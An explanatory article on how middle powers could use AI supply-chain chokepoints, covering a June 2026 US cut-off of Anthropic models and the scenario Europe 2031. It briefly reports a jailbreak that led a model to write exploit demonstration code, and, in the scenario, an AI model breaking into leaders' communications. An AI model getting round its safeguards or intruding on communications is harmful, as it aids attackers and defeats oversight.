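# Middle powers and AI chokepoints: how states other than the United States and China could shape advanced AI

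## Middle powers and their dependence on American AI

In debates about AI, a middle power is a state with real economic, technical or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI on its own. Britain, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are the usual examples. None of them has a developer that competes with the best American ones, so their banks, hospitals and ministries mostly rent AI from American companies over the internet. Some of them also make machines, memory chips or materials that those companies need. Policy writers increasingly discuss whether these supplies give middle powers a say over how advanced AI develops and the terms on which they may use it. Much of this writing starts from the worry that a US president might one day switch off foreign access. In June 2026 the US government did so for two of the world's most capable models, which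 stayed offline for 18 days.

### Who counts as a middle power

Lists of middle powers vary with their purpose. Earlier in 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a coalition of Britain, Canada, European countries, South Korea and Japan (Bergen and Nussbaum, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*). *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay on what it would take for middle powers to build their own top AI model, starts from the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees.

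Taiwan, India and the Gulf states appear on neither list, and each is hard to classify. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but few governments recognise it as a state, and its defence depends heavily on the United States. India has more than 1.4 billion people and nuclear weapons, and many would call it an emerging great power. It counts as a middle power only because its AI developers trail far behind American ones. The Gulf monarchies have money and energy for data centres, but they get their best chips and models from American firms, and the coalition of liberal democracies that Leicht envisions would exclude them.

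The European Union is hard to classify for a different reason. Its economy is about the size of China's, so as a single actor it might be too large to count as a middle power. But its 27 members keep their own foreign policies, and national governments issue the export licences. Under the definition above, India and the Gulf states qualify, the EU qualifies where its members act together, and Taiwan meets every criterion except diplomatic status.

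### Chokepoints, leverage and export controls

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, including those their developers have not released publicly. Training and running them takes compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by the German economist Clemens Fuest that Europe controls less than 5% of this compute. The chips come from a long supply chain, and at some steps only a few companies in the world can do the work. Such a step is a chokepoint if buyers cannot quickly replace it or find a way around it. The best-known example is EUV lithography, the printing of chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for it.

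Leverage is the ability to change what another state does because that state fears losing something you supply. A country can control a chokepoint and still have little leverage, for example because nobody believes it would stop deliveries or because the other side could hurt it more in return. Much of the disagreement over middle powers is about how often a chokepoint gives them leverage.

Governments usually use chokepoints through export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. American controls reach unusually far because the foreign direct product rule extends them to goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software. A Taiwanese factory may therefore need permission from Washington to sell a chip to a Chinese customer, even if the chip never enters the United States. In 2020 the US government used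 the rule to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from foreign chipmakers. Some of the products that a middle power might want to bargain with are therefore already partly under American law.

American export controls also apply when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule became very important in June 2026.

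### The cut-off of June 2026

In early April 2026, the San Francisco company Anthropic announced that roughly 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is strong at finding flaws in software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and wanted defenders to have it first, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, from sectors such as power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that the countries included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, India, Japan and South Korea. In early June Anthropic also offered access to the EU, after weeks of negotiation.

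On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with strong safeguards against misuse, went to the general public.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to deny both models to every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Lutnick had not named Mythos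 Preview, the model that partners abroad had gained access to ten days before. Accounts that say only that foreigners lost "Mythos" obscure this.

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal authorities for the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the bureau to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied that regulation,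 which concerns a short list of adversaries, to every foreigner. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the letter was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

Lawyers doubted that using a model is an export, because the user only sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, stay on the company's servers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, explained that the government's strongest reply rests on distillation. A rival can put an enormous number of questions to a model and train its own system on the answers, copying part of the original's ability, which makes access look like a slow transfer of technology. The essay found this unconvincing because the regulations exempt compiled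 software from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can, with effort, work back from it to the source code. Mayer Brown added that the bureau had concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that a bill pending in Congress would grant the power Lutnick assumed he already had. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

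If a prompt typed in a middle power such as Canada or South Korea counts as an export, the Commerce Department can block such prompts by sending a letter to any American developer, without new legislation or notice to the affected government.

Lutnick gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. The company understood that it was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many of them could find the same vulnerabilities and that all of them could produce the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, the order denied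 allies an ability that they could get from a Chinese model. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

The countries that lost access had nothing to do with any of this, which Leicht regards as the real lesson. Leicht describes US allies as collateral damage of a domestic dispute over cybersecurity, in which officials used export controls because they had no more precise tool. An ally could lose access without having given offence, and it had no dispute of its own to settle to regain that access.

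Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he allowed a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available to users worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced a milder form of the same government intervention. On 26 June it released its newest model family, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the US government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the company was acting at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. After more government testing, the company announced on 7 July that the models would be generally available on 9 July. A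 source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that companies need no permission. An executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing of AI models.

The two cases are often conflated. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) says the government "barred" OpenAI from a public release, whereas OpenAI described a request that it disliked but accepted. The distinction made little practical difference to a customer in Tokyo or Berlin. In some ways an informal request is harder to deal with than an order, because it leaves no document that a foreign government could contest.

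### How allies reacted

The cut-off came just before the G7 summit in Evian, France, and overshadowed the leaders' talks on AI. The French government moved fastest. On 16 June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the civil service would adopt a tool based on models from Mistral, a Paris company. The next day President Emmanuel Macron called the American order "strictly nationalist" but welcomed the fact that US officials now recognised the dangers of frontier models, and he promised more money for French AI, Newsday (2026) reported. He also led talks on a scheme under which "trusted partners" would get the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Few details of the scheme became public.

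Britain reportedly asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. A European Commission spokesman told Al Jazeera that any solution should not discriminate against partners (*US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances*, 2026). Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they accepted the situation and failed to diversify.

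These were appeals, purchases and subsidies. Carney's earlier plan for a coalition had included using its members' firms in the technology supply chain as leverage, but nobody at Evian is reported to have tried this. Access seems to have returned because Anthropic trained a new filter, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and negotiated with officials in Washington. Allied complaints may have helped, but the first relief went only to American organisations.

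Americans also lost the models for those 18 days, and older ones stayed on sale throughout, so the episode's importance can be overstated. But access remained narrower in some ways after the order ended. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, though comparable American organisations had received it. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only that month, and did not have the newer version. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier. Withholding Mythos 5.1 may therefore have been a single decision by one company, though Britain had no part in it.

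Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recommends that middle powers respond by cooperating more closely with one another. Winter-Levy argues that controlling a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost any future. Leicht still thinks leverage and negotiated access are the best course, but doubts that mutual dependence can restrain an administration this volatile.

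### Four strategies

Most proposals for middle powers follow one of four strategies or a mix of them. A country can offer its supplies, investment or political support in return for guaranteed access to American frontier models. Several countries can pool money, compute and researchers in a joint frontier lab meant to match the best models. A coalition can withhold supplies, or threaten to, until the United States and China agree to slow or stop work on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Or a country can leave the frontier to others and concentrate on using cheaper models well, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

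## What each country controls in the AI supply chain

Nvidia, an American company, designs about 86% of AI processors but owns no chip factory and relies on suppliers in East Asia and Europe to make them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each step is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing scores 1,410, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) 4,174, the packaging that joins memory to processor 8,100, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography 10,000.

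A supplier at such a step can do little harm by raising its price. If an input accounts for 0.5% of a processor's cost, doubling the input's price raises that cost by 0.5%, and buyers will pay it. But nobody can make the processor without the input, so Akimitsu concludes that the danger is losing the supply altogether. China is such a supplier of gallium, a metal of which it produces 99%.

### Wafers, resists and coating tools

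A chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. China smelts 87% of the world's raw silicon. But Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of China's silicon, according to Liu (2026) in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. Five firms make about 90% of all wafers. The two largest, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, are Japanese and together have roughly half the market. The others are in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea. A buyer that lost its Japanese wafers could turn to the other firms, but they could not fill the gap quickly because a new wafer plant takes two or three years to build.

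A chip factory, or fab, builds up circuits layer by layer, and ASML's *Strategic report* lists the steps for each layer. One machine deposits a film of material on the wafer, and another coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine, or scanner, projects the pattern onto the resist. Baking and developing then fix the pattern, gases etch away the material that the resist leaves exposed, and a last step strips off the remaining resist. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months.

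Japan is hardest to replace as a supplier of photoresist. Three Japanese companies, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, dominate the supply, according to ORF Middle East, the Gulf branch of an Indian think tank. Japanese firms sell around nine-tenths of the resists for the most advanced chips, and a state-backed Japanese fund bought JSR in 2024. South Korea, Germany and the United States have rival makers, and the American toolmaker Lam Research sells a dry resist that replaces the liquid. But a fab tunes its light dose, baking temperature and etching to one resist, so switching takes months of test wafers. Resist also spoils within months, so fabs can't stockpile several years' supply. Japan's position can still weaken. After Japan restricted chip chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own suppliers, Liu notes.

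Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, makes about nine in ten of the machines that spread the resist on the wafer and later bake and develop it. Each one feeds wafers directly into a lithography scanner, so a fab that buys a new scanner normally needs a new coating machine as well. The main alternative supplier, Screen, is Japanese too.

Middle powers have less control over chipmaking equipment as a whole. Five firms sell about 70% of it, and three of them are American. A handful of firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make the most advanced tools, according to *Preserving the Chokepoints*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If Japan withheld its coating tools from American fabs, the United States could withhold its etching and deposition tools from Japanese fabs.

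### How a Dutch machine prints a chip

The Rayleigh criterion, CD = k₁ × λ / NA, gives the smallest feature size (CD) that a lithography machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how widely the optics gather light. k₁ is a factor for the rest of the process, and engineers can reduce it to about 0.25 at best. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and reach an NA of 1.35. With a k₁ of 0.3, they can print features of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33, so the same k₁ gives about 12 nanometres. The newest EUV machines, called High NA, have an NA of 0.55 and reach about 7 nanometres.

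No lamp produces EUV light in useful amounts, so ASML makes it from tin. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin through a chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse turns it into plasma, which gives off the light. The strong pulse knocks up to 13 electrons off a tin atom, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. ASML repeats this process 50,000 times a second. The German company TRUMPF developed the laser with ASML and the optics maker Zeiss, according to its *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin*.

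Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and guides the light with mirrors instead of lenses. ZEISS builds this optical system, which weighs about 3.5 tons and has more than 35,000 parts. A large mirror collects the light from the plasma, and others spread it evenly over the mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer. The light bounces off the mask into a final set of mirrors, which shrink the pattern and project it onto the wafer. ASML's current standard model prints 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the previous model.

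ASML cannot make these machines without the German company Zeiss, so Germany has a chokepoint too, although discussions of middle powers rarely count it. The machines also contain American parts, which gives the US government a say over where they go.

ASML's *Financial performance* records 44 EUV machines as sold in 2024 and 48 in 2025, four of them High NA. In July 2026 ASML put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 for the year. It planned to add 30% for 2027, bringing capacity to about 85, and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2026) reported in October that the planned supply would not fully meet chipmakers' demand in either year.

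Nobody is close to selling an alternative EUV machine. ORF Middle East cites a December 2025 Reuters report that China had built a prototype that was not yet commercially viable. The think tank wants Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India to develop a rival scanner together, which it describes as a decade-long programme.

The more serious limit on the Dutch position is that a fab can print small features without EUV. It can expose the same layer several times with DUV light, shifted slightly each time, though this costs more, takes longer and causes more defects. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expect China's several hundred DUV machines to be able to print millions of high-end chips in 2026, which Huawei will package into AI processors. If that is right, a lack of EUV machines makes advanced chips more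 expensive and scarcer but does not rule them out. A buyer that went back to DUV would still depend on the Netherlands, however, because ASML also makes most of the best DUV machines.

### Taiwanese fabs and Korean memory

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's designs, has bought more EUV machines than any other chipmaker. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced chip fabrication at 92%, but that figure comes from a 2021 source. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel compete with it, so the share today is probably somewhat lower. Moving the rest would still be slow, because a new fab takes several years to build and engineers then need a long time to reduce the number of faulty chips.

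TSMC makes the processor, but its memory comes from other companies. An AI processor can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can deliver the numbers. Each time a model produces a piece of text, the processor has to read a large share of the model's parameters, which can fill hundreds of gigabytes. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) eases this bottleneck. Its makers grind memory chips very thin, stack eight or more of them, and run thousands of vertical connections through the stack. The stacks sit millimetres from the processor and connect to it through many more wires than a normal memory module does, so they can deliver far more data at once.

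Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Akimitsu reports that SK Hynix, the largest, has about 57% of the market. Subtracting the square of 57 (3,249) from the index of 4,174 leaves 925 for the squared shares of the other two firms, which shares of 22% and 21% match exactly (484 + 441). The two Korean companies together therefore have 78% or 79%. Micron is the obvious substitute, but it cannot quickly quadruple its output, and many of its plants are in Japan and Taiwan. Chinese memory makers are trying to catch up. Some processors for running trained models use ordinary graphics memory or on-chip memory instead, but the leading training processors all need HBM.

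Korean memory stacks then go to Taiwan, where TSMC mounts them next to the processor. TSMC does about 90% of this advanced packaging. Taiwan thus controls two consecutive steps, processor fabrication and packaging, and a halt there would stop the supply of finished AI processors sooner than any Dutch or Japanese measure.

Taiwan is the supplier least able to use its position. Chatham House notes that TSMC is strategically valuable to Taiwan but has to reckon with possible conflict with China. Taiwan relies on American support against an invasion, so it can hardly threaten to withhold chips from American companies. Its leaders have talked about the chokepoint mainly as a deterrent to Beijing. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and hinted that the machines would not work for an invader (Taipei Times, 2024).

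### Energy, engineers and other softer assets

Electricity has become a bottleneck for the data centres that house finished processors. Akimitsu reports that a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from under two in 2008. Parts of Europe have similar problems. Marciniak (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, after which the regulator told new ones to provide their own generation or storage. In West London, grid operators warned some housing developers that they might wait until 2037 for a connection.

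Countries with spare power can therefore offer it to AI developers. Canada, Norway and Sweden have large hydroelectric dams, and Chatham House suggests that the Nordic countries invest together in green data centres, making use of their cool climate. But developers can get energy in many other places, including the Gulf and American gas fields. A host government could switch off a data centre on its territory within minutes, but that would matter only if American developers had moved a large part of their computing there. So far they keep most of it in the United States.

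Britain's and Canada's best-known contribution to AI is their researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the research behind modern AI at Canadian universities, and DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, started in London in 2010. Chatham House calls DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014, for more than $500 million, a major strategic loss for Britain. Neither government controls what these researchers do, and many work for American companies. Canada does have its own AI developer, Cohere.

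DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its British companies are subject to British law. The British government could demand information from them or restrict what technology they send abroad, which might disrupt one of the world's leading AI developers for months. It could not gain control of the models this way, because Google owns them, runs them on servers in many countries and could move the most important staff and projects to California.

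Arm, based in Cambridge, sells the designs and the instruction set (the commands a processor can carry out) for many of the general-purpose processors that work alongside AI chips in servers. Its customers include Nvidia, Amazon and Google. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, owns about nine-tenths of Arm, so Britain does not have sole control over it. A ban on new licences would hurt slowly, because customers already hold licences and finished designs, and they could switch over several years to Intel's rival architecture or to RISC-V, which is free to use.

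The UK AI Security Institute has become unusually skilled at testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. Its testers can find flaws that developers have missed, but developers decide whether to give the institute access, as Anthropic showed by releasing Mythos 5.1 without British testing. American government testers and private evaluators offer similar testing. The institute's main value to Britain may be that it lets ministers judge for themselves what a model can do.

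India's engineers make up about 20% of the world's chip designers, according to ORF Middle East, although many work for the Indian offices of American companies. The Indian government expects domestic demand for chips to reach $110 billion by 2030. India is also one of the largest markets for American chatbots by number of users, and it could ban them quickly, as it did the Chinese app TikTok in 2020. Most of these users pay little or nothing, so a ban would hurt American companies' future growth more than their current revenue.

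### How long until a stoppage hurts

The times in the table are rough estimates of how long the rest of the world's AI industry could carry on before a complete stop at a given step affected it. They are based on how each step works, because suppliers and buyers rarely disclose the size of their stocks.

| Country and asset | Share today | Who could substitute, and how soon | Time until a stoppage hurts |
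|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: new EUV machines | 100% | China has a prototype; anyone else would need about a decade | One to two years |
| Netherlands: servicing of EUV machines | Nearly all; some customers do routine work | Stocks of parts and outside repairers, in part | Weeks to months |
| Germany: mirrors and lasers for EUV | All of ASML's supply | Nobody for years | Months for ASML, then as for new EUV machines |
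| Japan: photoresists | About 90% at the leading edge | South Korean, German and American makers, in one to two years | A few months |
| Japan: wafers | About half | Taiwan, Germany and South Korea, in two to three years | A few months |
| Japan: coating tools | About 90% | Hardly anyone outside Japan for years | A year or more |
| South Korea: HBM | 78–79% | Micron, in two to three years | Weeks to a few months |
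| Taiwan: advanced fabrication | 92% on older figures, probably lower now | Samsung, Intel and TSMC's own plants abroad, in three years or more | Weeks |
| Taiwan: advanced packaging | 90% | Intel and other packaging firms, in one to two years | Weeks |
| Britain: Arm's designs | Many server processors | Intel's architecture or RISC-V, in several years | Years |
| Britain: DeepMind's legal seat | One leading developer | Google could move the work within months | Months, for one company |
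| Britain: testing of models | No useful figure | American and private testers, now | Hardly at all |
| Britain and Canada: researchers | No useful figure | Recruits from elsewhere, over years | Years |
| Canada and Nordic countries: energy | Small share of AI data centres | The Gulf and the United States, in a few years | At once for data centres there, years for planned ones |
| India: engineers and users | 20% of chip designers | Engineers elsewhere, over years; no substitute for the users | Months for engineers, years for lost users |

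The effect of a Dutch cutoff would depend heavily on what exactly the government stopped. Suppose the Netherlands ended all deliveries of new EUV machines on 1 January 2027. ASML had shipped more than 200 by May 2024, according to the Taipei Times, and later sales plus the 65 or so planned for 2026 would bring the world total to about 340. Under ASML's plans, that total would have grown to 425 after one year and 535 after two, so the ban would leave the world with 20% fewer machines after one year and about 36% fewer after two. The loss of production capacity would be somewhat larger, because the newest machines print faster.

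This would affect AI companies less than the percentages suggest. EUV machines also print chips for phones and laptops, so TSMC could shift capacity to AI processors, whose buyers pay more. Existing machines would keep working for a long time, since about 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. AI processor output could therefore keep growing for a year or two after deliveries stopped.

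But that long life depends on maintenance. According to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, installed chipmaking tools need calibration, replacement of worn parts, software updates, repairs and visits by engineers from their manufacturer. ASML employs around 10,000 people in customer support, and service and upgrades brought in a quarter of its 2025 sales. In May 2024 Bloomberg quoted unnamed people who said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, and it also reported that ASML could shut the machines down remotely. ASML and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, so the evidence for both claims is thin.

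If ASML withdrew its staff and parts, and one in ten working EUV machines then failed each month, the world would lose 19% of its machines in two months, about as many as it would forgo in a year without new deliveries. After six months it would have lost 47%. This failure rate is an assumption, and the true rate could be higher or lower. Some customers, including TSMC, do part of the routine maintenance themselves under their contracts, and any fab that saw a dispute coming would stock up on parts. Wafers that had already passed their last EUV step would still become finished chips.

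The US government treats servicing as a separate means of control. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 it was pressing the Netherlands to stop the servicing of machines ASML had already sold to China. Fedasiuk and Torres also want restrictions on servicing and tighter limits on new machines. McGuire (2025) told a House committee that advanced Chinese fabs still had access to tools, components and servicing from American allies, particularly the Netherlands and Japan, and that this helped them keep their existing machines running.

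An HBM cutoff would reduce chip output sooner than a photoresist cutoff, because HBM joins the processor near the end of production. If Japan stopped selling photoresist, wafers already well advanced would still become chips for months. If South Korea stopped selling HBM, TSMC could keep making processors but would soon run short of memory to put next to them. If buyers held enough HBM for eight weeks, for example, Micron would still supply about 21% of what they need, so the stock would last about ten weeks (8 ÷ 0.79). Output of AI processors would then fall to roughly a fifth of its former level, and Micron's American owners would face strong pressure to serve American customers first.

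Even then, the processors already in data centres would keep running, and so would the models on them. A Korean stoppage would nearly stop the growth of the world's stock of AI processors. Chatbot users would notice little at first, but developers would notice sooner because training compute has doubled about every six months in the deep-learning era, according to an estimate Akimitsu cites. Two or three quarters without new processors would disrupt their plans for the next models.

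## How written scenarios treat middle powers

AI researchers who want officials to take fast progress seriously often publish scenarios, which are dated stories of one possible future with invented companies and politicians. The best known, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025 and follows an American AI company and its Chinese rival. *Europe 2031*, published in June 2026 by Juijn, van Baarsen and five other European authors, applies the format to a continent with no company at the frontier. It follows Caroline Dubois, a fictional trade official at the European Commission. It covers real events up to June 2026, then invented ones in which Europe enters each confrontation with Washington in a weaker position than the last.

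AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors wrote Europe 2031, and two of them helped write the Dutch national AI plan. The scenario's *About* page (2026) describes the story as a plausible future rather than a prediction, with dates that readers should not take literally. It names *AI 2027* as a major inspiration and credits Leicht with heavily shaping the plot.

### Europe 2031, step by step

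In the story, France and Germany respond to the AI boom in September 2026 with the package their political advisers prefer. They put €2 billion into a public research lab, announce four more large data centres and back a law requiring critical public services to run entirely on European cloud and AI software by 2032. None of this gives Europe anything to withhold. In June 2027 a Chinese developer releases an open-weight model that matches Mythos at hacking. Criminals use it for ransomware attacks, and the public bodies that switched early to European suppliers suffer most. The United States and China then both restrict open-weight frontier models, which leaves Europe more dependent on closed American ones.

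In one scenario, AI developers want far more chips by May 2028 than the world can make, and ASML's output of 85 EUV machines a year is the bottleneck. (ASML's real plans would reach that number a year earlier, so the shortage may be milder.) Washington fears that China will outbuild it and presses the Dutch to stop selling and servicing older immersion DUV machines there. The European Commission backs the Dutch, but several member states fear American retaliation. The Dutch then approach Japan and South Korea, which depend on American military support and have just received visits from senior US officials. Both are "politely unavailable". Washington threatens ASML with the foreign direct product rule, and the Dutch give in and get nothing in return.

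In April 2029 the US government begins to ration inference, the running of trained models for users. A new rule sorts countries into three tiers. Close allies keep unrestricted commercial access, while China, Russia and Iran get no access by default. About 100 countries in between, including most of Europe, may together receive no more than 25% of any American provider's frontier inference. European customers alone already use nearly that much, so sharing it with some 80 other countries roughly halves their supply. American developers lose little revenue, because compute is so scarce that they can sell the same capacity at home.

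The Commission turns to the Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law that allows trade retaliation against economic pressure. Tariffs on American cloud services would only raise prices for Europeans, so officials propose suspending the American labs' intellectual property protection and blocking American takeovers of European companies. The harshest proposed measure would restrict ASML from exporting to fabs in Arizona and servicing their machines. The Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and the three Baltic states vote against, Italy abstains, and the vote falls short of a qualified majority.

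The EU's voting rules make this outcome doubtful. A qualified majority requires 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The seven opponents named in the scenario have about 125 million of the EU's 450 million inhabitants, or 28%. If all the other countries voted yes, the measure would pass with 20 governments and 72% of the population. For it to fail, at least one more large country, such as Spain, would have to oppose it.

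The list of favoured countries also deserves more attention than it gets in the scenario. The top tier contains the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance plus Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. All four of the added countries hold a chokepoint, so holding one coincides with full access in the story, even though nobody bargains for it. Germany is the exception, ending up in the middle tier despite Zeiss's mirrors. The Dutch government, which votes against retaliation, therefore still has full access to lose, while the German government has already lost it.

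Such tiers had a real model in a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025, which divided the world into three groups for the purchase of AI chips. The rule put France and Germany in the top group and 17 other EU members, including Poland, in the middle one. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

In one scenario, southern Europe is in a debt crisis by March 2031, and Chinese state funds are lending it money. Washington worries that Beijing will gain influence over ASML. The US vice president calls the Dutch, German and French leaders and proposes a joint holding company that would give Washington the controlling vote on ASML's output, customers and technology transfer. In return, the US would pay for new factories in the United States and send every European a yearly payment that might start at €100. The three leaders decline without telling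 the other EU governments. The White House then publishes the offer and threatens to cut the EU off from American AI. China warns that it will review exports of rare earths and robots if the Dutch sign.

In one scenario, six European leaders fly to Washington, where their American hosts are secretly using an AI model that has broken into the Europeans' communications. The German and Polish leaders want the American deal, the Spanish prime minister prefers China and the French president wants to refuse both. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, wrote that the EU gives in and loses ASML, but the story breaks off before the leaders decide, and its epilogue, set in 2034, does not reveal their decision.

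The American threat works because the scenario assumes that Washington, through Taiwanese partners, has collected enough EUV machines and maintenance skill to manage without ASML for longer than Europe can manage without frontier AI. That is plausible for new machines but much less so for spare parts and engineers, and the scenario includes little explanation of how American or Taiwanese firms learned to replace them. If those firms had not, Europe could retaliate quickly, though it would still have to agree to do so.

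### How well the timing held up

Within days of the scenario's publication, the real US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. Schaefer counts two days between the events, and Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, counts one. The scenario's own page is dated 11 June and Anthropic received the order on 12 June, which supports Caudron. Schaefer may have counted two days because it was already late evening in Brussels, so Europeans lost the models early on 13 June.

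Schaefer took this as a sign that events had already overtaken the scenario's timeline, which puts such a block in 2029. But the real order only partly resembles the fictional rule, which is a permanent quota that Washington adopts because compute is scarce. The order was a short-lived response to a security concern, and Americans lost access to the models too. The Oxford Internet Institute noted reports that officials had chosen a ban on foreigners as a quick legal way to force a wider pause, rather than as a move against Europe.

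Juijn and colleagues foresaw that Washington would restrict access by imposing a licensing requirement without consulting allies. In their scenario, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea keep full access. But in June 2026 all four lost it along with everyone else.

### The recommendations

Europe 2031 also has a summary page, on which the authors make five recommendations:

- Attract massive investment in compute, energy and chips, partly through American companies, on terms that keep the data centres under European law and guarantee access to frontier models. The authors' forecast would put 15% of the world's AI compute in Europe by 2031.
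- Build a small coalition in which the Netherlands, Germany and France work with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea.
- Reform labour markets along Danish lines, so that companies can reorganise around AI while the state pays for retraining and income support.
- Expand robotics and industrial AI, screen foreign takeovers of manufacturers and open up industrial data to European developers.
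- Offer voters an attractive picture of life with AI, since fear of decline will not carry the other reforms.

The scenario calls for the coalition to pool chokepoints, talent and compute to secure access or demand safer models. It suggests that the coalition might matter most as a mediator between the United States and China. In the epilogue, Dubois says that Europe failed with ASML because it tried to coordinate 27 governments, and that nobody ever met with the Japanese or Koreans to compare positions.

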